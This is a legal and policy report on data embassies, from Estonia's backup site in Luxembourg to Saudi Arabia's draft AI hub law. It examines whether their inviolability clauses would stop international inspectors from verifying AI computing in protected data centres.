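# Data embassy inviolability and the inspection of AI data centres

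## Data embassies and why AI inspectors might need to enter them

A data embassy is a data centre, or a demarcated part of one, that is located in one country (the host state) but holds the machines and data of another (the guest state). The guest state controls it under special legal protections. In the model that Estonia and Luxembourg devised in 2017, the main protection is inviolability, which means the host's officials may not enter or search the site, or seize anything in it, without the guest state's consent.

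Estonia wanted a safe place for copies of its state registers. Other governments are now discussing hosting AI computing abroad on similar terms, which raises a problem that backup servers did not. If states agree to limit what anyone may do with powerful AI, they will want to check one another's data centres, and that will be difficult if officials may not enter them.

### Estonia's copies in Luxembourg

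Estonia's 1.3 million people vote, bank, pay tax and check their health records online, so the state is badly exposed when its servers fail. In 2007, cyberattacks hit the country for twenty-two days, according to Cerulus and O'Regan (2026) in *L'Estonia ha un piano digitale per difendersi dalla Russia*. The attackers took down 58 websites at once, including those of the government, most newspapers and several banks, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*. Estonia blamed Russia, and the Kremlin denied involvement. The attackers destroyed no data, but after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Estonians began to ask how the state's data would survive a military crisis, as Talmazan reported in *Why this tiny Baltic nation is building a digital embassy*.

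Estonia tested a commercial cloud with Microsoft in 2014, but the trial did not give the government the control it wanted. Siim Sikkut, then the government's chief information officer, told Talmazan that no private cloud company could offer full jurisdiction over the data. Estonia's foreign ministry therefore opened talks with another state, Luxembourg, which offered legal immunity and space in a government-owned data centre, according to a case study by OPSI, the public-sector innovation observatory of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The two prime ministers signed an agreement in June 2017. Kalantar (2017) described the aim as access to government data even when systems in Estonia are down.

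Estonia moved the first four databases to its data embassy in June 2019. A factsheet by e-Estonia (2020), the government's showcase for its digital services, lists ten: the court file system, the treasury's information system, the land registry, the land cadastre, the business registry, the population registry, the register of taxable persons, the register of identity documents, the pension insurance registry and the State Gazette, which publishes the country's laws. Some are real-time copies and others are periodic backups. Talmazan put the price at 200,000 to 300,000 euros a year.

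None of this resembles AI training. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) projected that the largest training run of 2030 could use tens of millions of accelerators (chips specialised for training or running AI models) and five gigawatts of power. An inspector looking for training on that scale would have little reason to visit a server room that stores land titles and pension records.

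The Luxembourg site is changing, though. The 2020 factsheet described a second phase in which some databases would go live, so the state would run services from Luxembourg as well as keep copies there. Cerulus and O'Regan found that phase under way in November 2026. Tõnu Grünberg, an architect of the new strategy, told them that every core service must stay fully operational whatever happens, and that Estonia was moving its systems to the data embassy and to other sites in Europe. The services are still registers and government applications. But a site that runs live software is harder to judge from its stated purpose than one that stores copies, because its workload can change from one day to the next.

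### From state backups to AI computing

Monaco was the second country to sign up, for a simpler reason than Estonia's. It covers about two square kilometres, so one disaster could destroy both a server and its backup. The Gouvernement Princier de Monaco's *The Principality and the Grand Duchy Linked by a New Bilateral Agreement* (2021) also cited the territory's small size. Monaco signed its agreement with Luxembourg on 15 July 2021, and Luxembourg's parliament approved it on 9 November 2022, according to DLA Piper's *New Monaco data embassy in Luxembourg* (2022). The site, in Bissen, holds a digital twin of Monaco's government cloud.

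Monaco's data embassy agreement with Luxembourg, which appears in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation de l’Accord entre le Grand-Duché de Luxembourg* (2022), bars anyone with administrative, judicial, military or police functions from entering without Monaco's consent. This applies to officials of foreign bodies as well as Luxembourg's own, whereas Estonia's earlier agreement names only Luxembourg's officials. The Monaco clause was presumably not written with AI inspectors in mind, but its wording would cover an inspector from a third country.

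Bahrain passed a statute instead of negotiating with one guest state at a time. The Kingdom of Bahrain's *Legislative Decree No. 56 of 2018* (2018) applies to foreign customers, whether governments or private firms, of cloud companies with data centres in Bahrain. Bahrain's cabinet designates which foreign states and which data centres the law covers. For designated states and data centres, the courts, authorities and laws of the customer's home state have exclusive jurisdiction over the customer's content. A home court can order the cloud company to disclose or preserve data. The company must then inform Bahrain's Attorney General, and a Bahraini judge or the Attorney General enforces a final order on request. If the cabinet withdraws a designation, the protection lasts another 120 days.

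The decree defines content broadly, to include software, data and any computational results that a customer derives from the service. A model that a foreign company trained on rented servers in Bahrain would seem to fit that definition, although the decree was written in 2018 with ordinary cloud computing in mind.

Interest in hosting AI this way grew quickly in 2025 and 2026. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would offer several kinds of protected data centre to foreign states and companies. Digital Watch's *Digital Embassies for Sovereign AI* (2026) summarises a World Economic Forum session, held in Davos in January 2026, on a common framework for such sites. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, argued that AI data centres need a great deal of water and electricity, and that a country without enough of these can put its data centre in a country that has them.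 Alexandre Fasel, a Swiss state secretary, wanted a "Vienna Convention for digital embassies" so that each pair of states would not have to start from scratch. The Forum planned to publish a draft in Jeddah in April 2026 and to consult on it for a year.

At the same session Cathy Li, who heads the Forum's AI centre, suggested that a government could keep its training data and training runs at home and send only inference (the day-to-day running of a finished model) abroad. If guest states did this, data embassies would host few of the large training runs that most worry the people who propose AI agreements. An inspector would still have to check that they did, because many accelerators that run a model can also train one.

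In March 2026 drones hit Amazon Web Services data centres in the Gulf region. Airports came to a standstill and a stock market shut, according to *Data embassies*, an opinion piece in Internet Policy Review by Nighat Nighat of the Aapti Institute in Bengaluru. Nighat argues that the war made data embassies mainstream, but that what they sell is partly an illusion because their chips and cloud software come from a handful of American companies. The strikes gave every government a new reason to keep a copy of its systems elsewhere, but weakened the claim of Bahrain and Saudi Arabia to be the safe place to keep it. Similar worries about war have affected Europe, where Britain and Norway announced on 12 November 2026 that they might host data embassies for each other, as Cerulus and O'Regan reported.

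It is unclear how much AI computing will move into protected sites. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) sorts the possible uses into four tiers: backup, restarting essential systems from abroad, running public services from abroad, and access to computing or AI that a state cannot build for itself. The Institute considers only backup well established, and regards demand for the other three as uncertain and their economics as unproven. An AI inspector would be concerned with the fourth tier, which is also where private cloud and chip companies have the most control over what happens inside the sites.

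### Territory, jurisdiction and inviolability

People who describe data embassies often treat three different ideas as one. Sikkut told Talmazan that under the deal with Luxembourg "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". The Luxembourg government's page describes the data centres as sovereign territory of the country that owns the data. Whether these descriptions are right makes a practical difference to an inspector, and they are wrong about territory.

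The site remains Luxembourg's territory, just as the land under a conventional embassy remains the host country's. The government's explanatory memorandum to parliament on the Estonian agreement, printed in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy“* (2017), stated that the centre is not legally an embassy. It also stated that the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, the 1961 treaty that governs embassies, does not apply to the agreement, although the drafters borrowed heavily from it. Estonia pays rent, and either side can end the arrangement with 24 months' notice, terms that would be unusual for sovereign territory. Monaco's agreement states that the premises are on Luxembourg's territory and that Luxembourg owns them through a majority stake in the data centre company LuxConnect. Mando Rachovitsa, a legal scholar at the University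 of Nottingham, also places the centre in Luxembourg's territory and describes the arrangement as a one-of-a-kind treaty regime, in an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026).

Bahrain's decree deals almost entirely with jurisdiction, meaning whose law governs the data and whose courts can give orders about it. It has no clause about who may enter the building.

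Inviolability determines who may enter the building. Luxembourg granted it to Estonia, but Luxembourg's own law still has some force at the site. International and European Union law govern the agreement, and Luxembourg's law supplements them where it applies.

Bahrain and Luxembourg can both claim to have data embassies, but only Luxembourg's version would keep an inspector out. Suppose an official in each country wants to count the accelerators in a protected data centre and read the logs of what they have computed. Internet Policy Review calls Bahrain's decree a data embassy law, but the accelerators there belong to the building and are not customer content, so the decree doesn't prevent the official from counting them. Other Bahraini law determines whether the official may enter. If the logs count as customer content, an order to disclose them must come from the customer's home state.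 In Luxembourg, the official can neither count the accelerators nor read the logs without the guest state's approval, except in emergencies such as fires.

### What an inspection would try to establish

Belfield's paper, one of the fuller accounts of what AI inspectors might do, proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Large data centres would first send regular, anonymised usage reports. Inspectors would later confirm that nobody had tampered with the chips, that the reports matched the hardware, and that no chips had been smuggled in or out. To do this, they would need to answer four questions, some of which depend much more than others on entering the data centre.

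An inspector would first establish how many accelerators the site holds, and of what type. Belfield notes that 10^26 operations had become a common threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run. An H100, an Nvidia accelerator released in 2022, performs about 10^15 operations per second at its peak. If it runs at 40 per cent of that in practice, it completes about 3 × 10^21 operations in 90 days, so a run of 10^26 in that time takes roughly 32,000 H100s. With a chip four times as fast, it would take 8,000, so an inspector who counted the chips correctly but mistook their type could misjudge the site's capacity by a factor of four. The guest state can send a list of serial numbers from anywhere, and Belfield proposes a registry of unique chip identifiers to compare it with. To confirm that the listed chips are in the racks, either somebody the other parties trust has to inspect them, or the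 chips need a reliable way to prove their identity and location over a network.

Establishing that there are no undeclared accelerators is harder. Belfield describes an idea from Shavit (2023) in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is working on. However, the auditor can only challenge listed chips. Power and cooling give some indication from outside that a building contains more than its owner declared. But if the data embassy is one locked room in a larger data centre, the inspector may be able to examine everything around it and still see only cables going through a wall. Inspectors therefore need entry more for this question than for the count. Even then, a clean result covers only the rooms they saw and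 does not rule out a second site.

Physical entry helps inspectors least in finding out what the accelerators are running. A rack that is training a model looks much like one that is answering customers' queries, and e-Estonia says that even the data embassy looks like any other data centre from the inside. The evidence is in logs, network traffic, usage reports and the contents of memory, most of which could be sent off site electronically if the guest state allowed it. The protection of data and communications is therefore a bigger legal obstacle here than the inviolability of the premises.

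The last question is whether the monitoring equipment is intact, and here the case for entry is strongest. If chips carry features that report their location or record their use, a remote inspector relies on reports from the same devices that a cheating state would have tampered with. Somebody has to examine seals, casings and connections by hand, though a sample of the chips is enough. If a state has altered 1 per cent of the accelerators at a large site, a random sample of 300 will include at least one altered chip about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95). This figure holds only if the inspector would recognise tampering on sight and if the inspector, rather than the guest state, picks the sample. An inspectorate would therefore need access to all of the hardware, even if it left most of it untouched.

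Inspectors would need only limited access to a site. They could learn much of what it is running without entering, provided they trusted the equipment that produced the evidence. But they would have much less reason to trust that equipment without an occasional visit to check it and to look for undeclared hardware.

### AI agreements in December 2026

As of December 2026, no international AI agreement known to be in force gives a state or an international body the right to inspect another state's data centres. There are only talks and proposals.

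The United States and China have gone furthest in talking about it. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Donald Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, and China said AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described a further understanding that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that neither side's written statements mentioned it. The most concrete arrangements date from September, when the US announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). The channel carries only what each government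 decides to report, and neither has announced any way for the other to check.

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its contents as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. "Independent checks" could mean an outside audit of a company's safety tests or foreign inspectors in a server hall, and states have yet to negotiate a text that would settle which. In a separate UN process on weapons with little or no human oversight, states agreed in November to talks that aim at regulation by 2028, according to a Reuters report on Chronicle.lu. That process does not cover the data centres that train AI models.

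Inviolability and AI inspection have therefore not yet come into conflict. No AI inspectorate exists, so none has been refused entry to a data embassy. Luxembourg's parliamentary papers and the press accounts of the Estonian and Monegasque sites also record no case of a guest state turning away a host-state official. Belfield expected that institutions such as an AI inspectorate might take years or decades to build, but Luxembourg's agreements are already signed, and Estonia is moving live services into a site whose rules it settled when it planned to store backups there.

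## What the inviolability clauses protect

Estonia's 2017 agreement with Luxembourg protects the data embassy's room, the machines in it, the data on them, and the traffic in and out. An AI inspection could involve all of these. The wording differs for each, so an inspector whom Estonia had allowed into the room might still have no right to unplug a chip or open a log file. The full English text of the agreement's ten articles appears in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2017), the bill for its approval by Luxembourg's parliament.

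The drafters borrowed from the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, but in several places they gave Estonia slightly more or slightly less protection than an embassy would get. Some of those differences affect what an inspector could do.

### The room

Article 1 defines the premises as a dedicated data centre space that Luxembourg provides for Estonian data, information systems and equipment. Article 3 makes this space inviolable and exempts it from search, requisition, attachment and execution. (Courts use attachment and execution to freeze or seize property, usually for a creditor.) Except in an emergency, no Luxembourg official may enter without prior approval from Estonia's authorised representative. The clause therefore blocks the simplest form of inspection, walking in and counting the accelerators.

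The inviolability clauses are modelled on Article 22 of the Vienna Convention, under which the host's agents may enter an embassy only if the head of the mission consents. Article 22 also obliges the host to guard the embassy. Article 4 of the Estonian agreement similarly requires Luxembourg to protect the room as well as it protects itself, and the government told parliament that this meant meeting NATO's standards for physical security.

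An official whom Estonia lets in may do only what Estonia agreed to. The exemption from search is separate from the ban on entry, so a safety officer admitted to inspect the wiring cannot use the visit to open the server cabinets.

Inviolability covers only the dedicated space, not the whole building. Any plant room, loading bay or electricity meter outside that space remains under ordinary Luxembourg law. This matters little for a room that stores state registers, but a large AI cluster needs far more electrical and cooling equipment. If that equipment stood outside the protected space, an inspector could learn something about the cluster from it.

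### The machines

Article 5 treats the equipment and licences that Estonia has installed on the premises as Estonian state assets, immune from every form of legal process. A Luxembourg court therefore cannot order anyone to hand over an accelerator for examination. The nearest rule in the Vienna Convention is again in Article 22, which makes the furnishings and other property in an embassy immune from search, requisition, attachment and execution.

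Article 5 grants immunity and Article 3 grants inviolability, a difference that could matter to someone who wants to test a chip. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) signed a similar agreement with Luxembourg for its own data in June 2022, modelling parts of it on Estonia's. Raab-Gray and Marelli (2025), in *Inviolability in the digital era*, explain that immunity applies only when there is some link to legal proceedings. Inviolability forbids any interference and obliges the host to protect whatever it covers. A court order to remove a chip would plainly breach Article 5. A technical test, such as plugging in a diagnostic device, might not breach it, because the test needs no court.

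That argument would probably not help an inspector much. Raab-Gray and Marelli add that treaties often use the word "immunity" for an organisation's property when the protection is really a form of inviolability, so arbitrators might give the word little weight. The chip is also in a room that the official may not enter or search, and its memory contains data that another article protects.

Article 1 limits the equipment covered in ways that suit a backup site better than an AI cluster. Estonia must own the machines, and they must be for storing data and information systems. Governments and companies often rent accelerators or pay a cloud company to run them. Rented chips would fall outside Article 5, although the premises housing them would still be inviolable. The ICRC obtained a wider clause. As Raab-Gray and Marelli point out, it does not depend on ownership, so it covers rented machines.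 Its definition of equipment also includes virtual machines and private networks.

Article 1 also requires the two states' competent authorities to agree on the equipment. Luxembourg's authority is the government's IT centre. If both sides follow the text, Luxembourg should already know what Estonia has installed, and an inspector interested in accelerators could start with the record of the agreed equipment without entering the data embassy. But the agreement gives Luxembourg no right to check that record against what is in the racks.

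### The data

Under Article 6(1), all data and information systems that Estonia stores on the premises count as archives of the Estonian state. Article 6(2) makes those archives inviolable. This broad legal fiction covers material that is not an archive in the ordinary sense, such as a log of which job ran on which chip. Because Estonia stores the log on the premises, Luxembourg may not search it. Data need not be secret, old or important to be protected.

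Usage logs are data about data, but they may still count as "data" under an inviolability clause. Raab-Gray and Marelli concluded that the word in the ICRC's agreement must include such records, for example of who opened which file. Both work for the ICRC, which benefits from a broad reading, and their argument rests partly on the agreement's purpose of letting the ICRC work confidentially and by its own principles. That part does not carry over to Estonia, but their argument from the broad ordinary meaning of "data" does. If arbitrators accepted it, the logs that could best show an inspector what a cluster has been computing would have the same protection as the land registry.

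The corresponding rule in the Vienna Convention, Article 24, makes a mission's archives and documents inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be". CCDCOE's *Diplomatic and consular law*, a guide from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, extends this to electronic correspondence. The Estonian clause covers what Estonia stores "in the premises", and Article 6(2) refers to "the archives of the premises". The clause has no phrase equivalent to "wherever they may be".

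The omission could help an inspector. Suppose a protected AI cluster sends fault reports to the company that supplied its chips, and the company keeps them at an office in Luxembourg City. If those reports were an embassy's archives, Article 24 would arguably still protect them there, but the wording of Article 6 would not protect them once they arrived. The ICRC's own agreement closes this gap by making the organisation's data inviolable wherever they are, even if a service provider holds them.

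The two agreements also define data and information systems differently. Estonia's definition covers assets "stored" on the equipment, whereas the ICRC's covers assets "stored and processed". A log file on a disk fits either definition, but the numbers held briefly in an accelerator's memory during a training run fit comfortably only within the ICRC's. An inspector could rarely read that memory without entering the room or getting Estonia's help, so this difference would seldom matter by itself.

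### The traffic

Article 6(3) gives the site's official communications the same treatment as those of a diplomatic mission. Article 6(4) allows Estonia to encrypt them and to use diplomatic couriers. Article 6(5) rules out censorship, restrictions "of any kind" and anything that would harm the communications' confidentiality. Luxembourg therefore may not tap the cable to read what the machines send and receive.

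The rules on codes and couriers come from Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, which also makes a mission's official correspondence inviolable. The ban on restrictions is worded more broadly than anything in Article 27. A host worried about AI might want to cap the bandwidth between a protected site and other data centres, to make it harder to pool their chips in one training run. Article 6(5) appears to forbid that, even though a cap would reveal nothing about the content of the traffic.

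Luxembourg's parliament had no reason to think about such cases in 2017. The committee that examined the bill reported that the risk of an online attack was fairly small because the centre would have no link to the internet, according to the Chambre des Députés' *Dossier consolidé Projet de loi 7185* (2023). Estonia now plans a site that runs live services, which would have much more traffic to protect.

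It is less clear whether the host may measure the traffic without reading it. Estonia can encrypt everything, so a tap would mostly reveal how much data moved and when. That could still help an inspector, because a cluster that answers queries from thousands of users has a different traffic pattern from one that trains a model for weeks. Any network operator has to know roughly how much its cables carry, so it would be odd if that knowledge alone breached the agreement. But an official who recorded the pattern to work out what the machines were doing would be much closer to harming the "confidential nature" of the communications.

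### Why the two states wrote their own treaty

The preamble describes the agreement as "in the spirit of" the Vienna Convention but says the Convention "is not sufficient" as a legal framework for hosting data and information systems. The preamble doesn't explain why, but scholars have offered some reasons.

The Convention protects diplomatic missions, which exist to represent a state, negotiate for it and report home. Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept* summarises the diplomacy scholar Jovan Kurbalija's argument that a protected data vault does none of this and doesn't engage with the society around it. If he is right, the vault is not "used for the purposes of the mission", as the Convention's definition of an embassy's premises requires, and Article 22 does not apply to it.

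Other scholars have tried to extend parts of the Convention to digital systems, with more success for archives than for buildings. Eileen Denza, who wrote the standard commentary on the Convention, discussed archives in connection with *Bancoult*, an English case involving a leaked American diplomatic cable. Raab-Gray and Marelli report that she argued Article 24 must cover cyberspace and computer storage outside the host state, because states now keep their records electronically and the article could not otherwise protect their confidentiality.

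Raab-Gray and Marelli say only that a separate, dedicated part of a rented data centre could arguably be an international organisation's premises. Servers shared with other customers would not be enough. They found no explicit endorsement even of the argument for dedicated space. Stefano Dominelli, a legal scholar at the University of Genoa, has asked similar questions about virtual embassies and diplomatic email, and describes the internet as a stress test for the 1961 rules.

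Estonia and Luxembourg wrote the protections into a treaty of their own, so they did not need scholars to settle this question. Luxembourg's parliament approved the bill by 58 votes to 2. The Council of State, which reviews bills, had made no comment on the agreement's text, so the parliamentary papers are little help in interpreting ambiguous words such as "stored".

The Luxembourg government's memorandum to parliament denied that the site was an embassy or that the Convention applied to it. It also stated that the agreement gives no privileges or immunities to individuals, which leaves a gap in the guest state's protection. An accredited diplomat is immune from arrest and need not testify, but the agreement gives neither protection to a technician who maintains the Estonian servers. Estonia could still argue that its employees have some immunity for official acts under general international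 law, and the notes and files on the premises would remain protected. But Luxembourg's police, who cannot enter the premises, could question the technician elsewhere about what the machines do.

The protection comes from a bilateral agreement, so it binds only Luxembourg and Estonia. If a third state's intelligence service broke into the Luxembourg servers to find out what they were running, it might violate other rules of international law, but not this agreement. By contrast, nearly every state has joined the Vienna Convention, and CCDCOE describes its rules as broadly reflecting customary law, which binds even states that have not joined.

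Even full embassy status would offer limited protection against third states. *The rules disconnected from territorial integrity*, a book chapter on cyber-espionage, concludes that the Convention's rules on archives and correspondence apply online, but only between the state that sends a mission and the state that receives it. On the chapter's reading, third states must leave diplomatic data alone in transit, but the Convention does not stop them from spying on data stored on a computer.

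Mando Rachovitsa addresses the same problem in the 2026 paper whose abstract Legal Theory Blog published. She examines third states' duties towards the data centre under diplomatic law, the law of armed conflict and the principle of sovereignty, covering both physical attacks and cyberattacks. She also analyses the duties Estonia and Luxembourg have towards each other under diplomatic law and the European Union's cybersecurity law.

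Rachovitsa describes the treaty as assigning "diplomatic status" to the data centre, which seems to contradict the Luxembourg government's memorandum. The disagreement may be mostly about labels, since both accept that the treaty gives the site protections of a diplomatic kind. But the label could matter where the treaty doesn't address a question. If the site has diplomatic status, arbitrators might fill the gap from the Vienna Convention, for instance by protecting Estonian data "wherever they may be". If the memorandum is right, they should mostly keep to the treaty's wording, except on official communications, where Article 6(3) brings in the Convention's rules by referring to the treatment of diplomatic missions.

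A bilateral text is also easier to change. Estonia and Luxembourg can amend theirs by written agreement, and the amendment takes effect thirty days after both have confirmed that their domestic procedures are complete. They could add a clause on AI inspection without reopening the Vienna Convention. But an inspectorate would have to read every data embassy agreement separately. Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope* reported in May 2025 that the United Arab Emirates had recently made such agreements with France and Italy, and the Estonia-Luxembourg agreement does not determine what those allow.

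### Saudi Arabia's three kinds of hub

Saudi Arabia's draft is the clearest attempt so far to offer this kind of protection to the AI industry. The Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), the kingdom's technology regulator, published the ten-page draft Global AI Hub Law on 14 April 2025 and took comments until 14 May. The term "AI" appears only in the draft's title, according to CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025). The text refers to "advanced technologies" instead.

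A hub is a data centre in Saudi Arabia, or a physically isolated and clearly demarcated part of one. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) distinguishes the three kinds of hub by who runs them and whose data they host. The table combines its account with CMS's.

| | Private Hub | Extended Hub | Virtual Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The guest state | An approved operator | A service provider incorporated in Saudi Arabia |
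| Who uses it | Only the guest state | The operator or its subscribers | The provider's customers |
| Whose law applies | The guest state's | The guest state's | For customer content, that of the customer's home state |
| Treaty with Saudi Arabia | Required | Required | Not required |
| Diplomatic-style privileges | Yes | Disputed | None |

The Private Hub in Saudi Arabia's draft AI hub law is the closest to Estonia's data embassy in Luxembourg. Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* quotes the draft as offering "appropriate immunities and privileges for the staff, premises, communications, data and technology stack". A treaty between Saudi Arabia and the guest state would set the details.

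The list resembles the one in the Estonian agreement, with two differences that would make inspection harder. It includes staff, so Saudi officials might not be able to question the technicians. It also lists "technology stack" where the Estonian agreement lists equipment and licences. A technology stack would naturally include accelerators and the software that runs on them, even if they aren't used for storage.

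A Virtual Hub works much more like Bahrain's law. The courts and authorities of a customer's home state have exclusive jurisdiction over the customer's content, and Saudi authorities would help enforce their orders. Pinsent Masons reports that Saudi Arabia could still act if it reasonably considered that the hosting might harm the kingdom or another state. None of the law firms describes protection for the building. A Saudi inspector could presumably enter and count the chips under ordinary Saudi law, but would need the home state's cooperation to see what a customer had stored.

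Lawyers disagree about Extended Hubs, which matter most for AI. Al Tamimi & Company's article-by-article review of the draft, *Saudi Arabia Unveils Draft AI Law* (2025), reports that the provisions for Private Hubs also apply to Extended Hubs unless the parties agree otherwise.

O'Connell (2025), in *KSA*, a note for the law firm Bird & Bird, attributes diplomatic privileges only to Private Hubs. CMS thinks the draft hints at similar privileges for Extended Hubs but finds its wording "not crystal clear". Singh (2025), in *Saudi Arabia Invites Global Feedback on Draft Global AI Hub Law*, an article for a business consultancy's news site, calls the privileges "limited" and says they depend on the treaty and the regulator's rules.

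Al Tamimi & Company's reading seems most likely. O'Connell does not discuss whether Extended Hubs have privileges, so his note is weak evidence that they don't. Al Tamimi & Company also summarises a termination clause under which privileges continue for a time at "any Private Hub or Extended Hub", which would make little sense if Extended Hubs had none. The CST (2025) notice announcing the draft refers to levels of "sovereignty and privileges" in describing the hubs meant for companies.

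The disagreement is about what happens if a treaty does not address inviolability. Saudi Arabia and a guest state could settle the question either way with one sentence in their treaty. If they did not, an Extended Hub would be inviolable on Al Tamimi & Company's reading and probably open to Saudi officials on Singh's.

The commentators also disagree about whose data an Extended Hub would hold. O'Connell says it would host data for the guest state and be managed by an outside operator. Singh similarly presents it as a solution for a government that cannot run its own infrastructure. Clyde & Co says the operator would host data for itself or its own subscribers. The CST notice supports Clyde & Co's reading, because it offers Private Hubs to countries, and Extended and Virtual Hubs to "major AI and Cloud Computing companies" that want to serve customers worldwide. If Al Tamimi & Company is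 right about the privileges and Clyde & Co is right about the users, the draft would let a private AI company operate under protections that Luxembourg has granted to states.

All this depends on a law that Saudi Arabia does not appear to have passed. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* lists the draft as not enacted. In June 2026 a technology vendor's press release on AETOSWire described it as still under review, though this is weak evidence. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (July 2026) lists nine new Saudi policies, frameworks and consultations on AI and data, but not the hub law. The final text could settle the dispute about Extended Hubs, since the consultation gave companies and governments a chance to complain about unclear wording.

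### Company models and training clusters

Governments and companies are discussing protected sites for AI, but the only detailed clauses in force date from when data embassies were for backups. Those clauses might cover a company's AI work, depending on who trains the model, who owns the chips and who keeps the weights (the numbers a model learns in training, and the part most worth stealing).

The easiest case is a government that trains its own model on its own machines. If Estonia did this in Luxembourg and stored the weights there, the weights would be data "stored by the Republic of Estonia in the premises" and therefore archives. Article 6 does not require archives to record acts of government, so a language model would qualify as easily as a population register.

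Suppose instead that Estonia licenses a model from a company and keeps a copy of the weights on its own servers in Luxembourg. That copy would be an Estonian archive even though the company owns the model, because status under Article 6 depends on who stores the data. The company's other copies would not be Estonian archives, and an inspector with powers in the company's home country could ask to see them.

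The result could be different under the general law on archives, where scholars consider who controls the data. Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, whom Raab-Gray and Marelli discuss, argue that an organisation controls data if it can access, change, delete or transfer them. Many companies keep the weights of their most valuable models to themselves and let customers only send queries and receive answers. Weights kept this way would fail this test, even if they were on a server in a guest state's protected room. The queries and answers might still pass.

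But control does not have to be exclusive. In the *Tehran Hostages* case, the International Court of Justice found that Iran remained in breach of Article 24 while militants held papers from the American embassy. Raab-Gray and Marelli infer that documents can remain archives after the mission has lost sole control of them. A government and a company that could both change a model might therefore be able to claim protection for it.

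The Estonian agreement is least suited to a company training its own model for its own customers. Estonia would not be storing the weights, so Article 6 would not make them archives. If the company owned the accelerators, Article 5 would not cover them. The space is for hosting "Estonian data and information systems", and a commercial training run for customers around the world is hard to fit under that description. The committee report to parliament described Article 7 as ensuring that the centre serves only the purposes set out in the agreement. A company's cluster would therefore have to stand outside the protected space or put Estonia in breach of the agreement. Luxembourg's officials would still need Estonia's approval to enter the space and check whether it held such a cluster.

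A guest state could get around much of this by buying the chips and storing the weights itself, then letting the company use both. This would satisfy the wording of Articles 5 and 6 even though the company did all the work. The arrangement would still have to qualify as hosting Estonian information systems, which would be easier to argue for a state-owned AI laboratory, or for a model the government used in its own services, than for an ordinary commercial product.

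The agreement's reference to equipment for storage does not by itself exclude AI training. If accelerators fell outside the agreement because they are for computation, so would the processors that run a land registry, yet Estonia may host information systems as well as data. An accelerator differs from a registry server's processor only in scale and purpose. The agreement sets no limit on computing power, presumably because nobody thought in 2017 that a data embassy might need such a limit.

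Saudi Arabia's draft avoids most of these difficulties because it lists data and technology as protected in their own right, so nothing has to be called an archive. A company training a model for its own customers could not use a Private Hub, which is for the guest state alone, but Clyde & Co describes the Extended Hub as meant for such users. According to Pinsent Masons, the guest state would have to guarantee that the operator followed the relevant laws. It would therefore need some way to check on the company, even if nobody else could. Al Tamimi & Company adds that operators remain subject to Saudi law outside the hub unless they have a specific exemption. A Saudi court might therefore be able to obtain records kept at an operator's ordinary office in Riyadh.

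The computing power involved could be large. According to Computer Weekly, Nvidia announced in May 2025 that it would ship 18,000 of its newest accelerators to a Saudi state fund, the first of several hundred thousand planned within five years. Eighteen thousand chips a little under twice as fast as an H100, running at 40 per cent of peak, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 90 days, and Nvidia's Blackwell chips are faster than that. The chips in the announcement have a Saudi owner and would not become inviolable just because the law had passed. But if a foreign company installed as many in an Extended Hub, then on Al Tamimi & Company's reading, they would have the same protection as a Private Hub full of state records, unless the company's government had a treaty with Saudi Arabia that provided otherwise.

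## Whether host-state inspectors could enter

A Luxembourg official who wants to inspect Estonia's data embassy needs permission from the authorised representative, whom Estonia names through diplomatic channels. The agreement, whose text appears in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), sets no deadline for an answer, and an official who receives no reply may not enter. It also does not oblige Estonia to give reasons for a refusal.

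Sending a private auditor instead of a state inspector would not help. Article 3(2) bars people who exercise public authority, which might not include a hired auditor. But Article 3(1) makes the premises inviolable against everyone, and according to the Luxembourg government's memorandum to parliament, nobody may enter without Estonia's authorisation. Luxembourg has also promised to protect the premises against intrusion, so it could hardly send someone in without that authorisation.

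If Estonia refuses entry, Luxembourg can look for an exception in the agreement, rely on general international law, or press Estonia to consent. Officials could enter at once only in an emergency, and then to deal with the danger rather than to collect evidence.

### Emergencies

Luxembourg's officials may enter without Estonia's express consent only under Article 3(2). It provides that consent "shall be presumed in case of fire or other emergencies" that require immediate protective action, if the emergency could also endanger safety.

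Estonia accepted less protection for its servers against emergency entry than an embassy would have. The rule it agreed to resembles the one for consulates. Under Article 31 of the 1963 Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, the host may assume the consent of the head of a consulate if a fire or other disaster requires prompt protective action. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations has no such exception for embassies, so firefighters need the head of mission's consent even during a fire.

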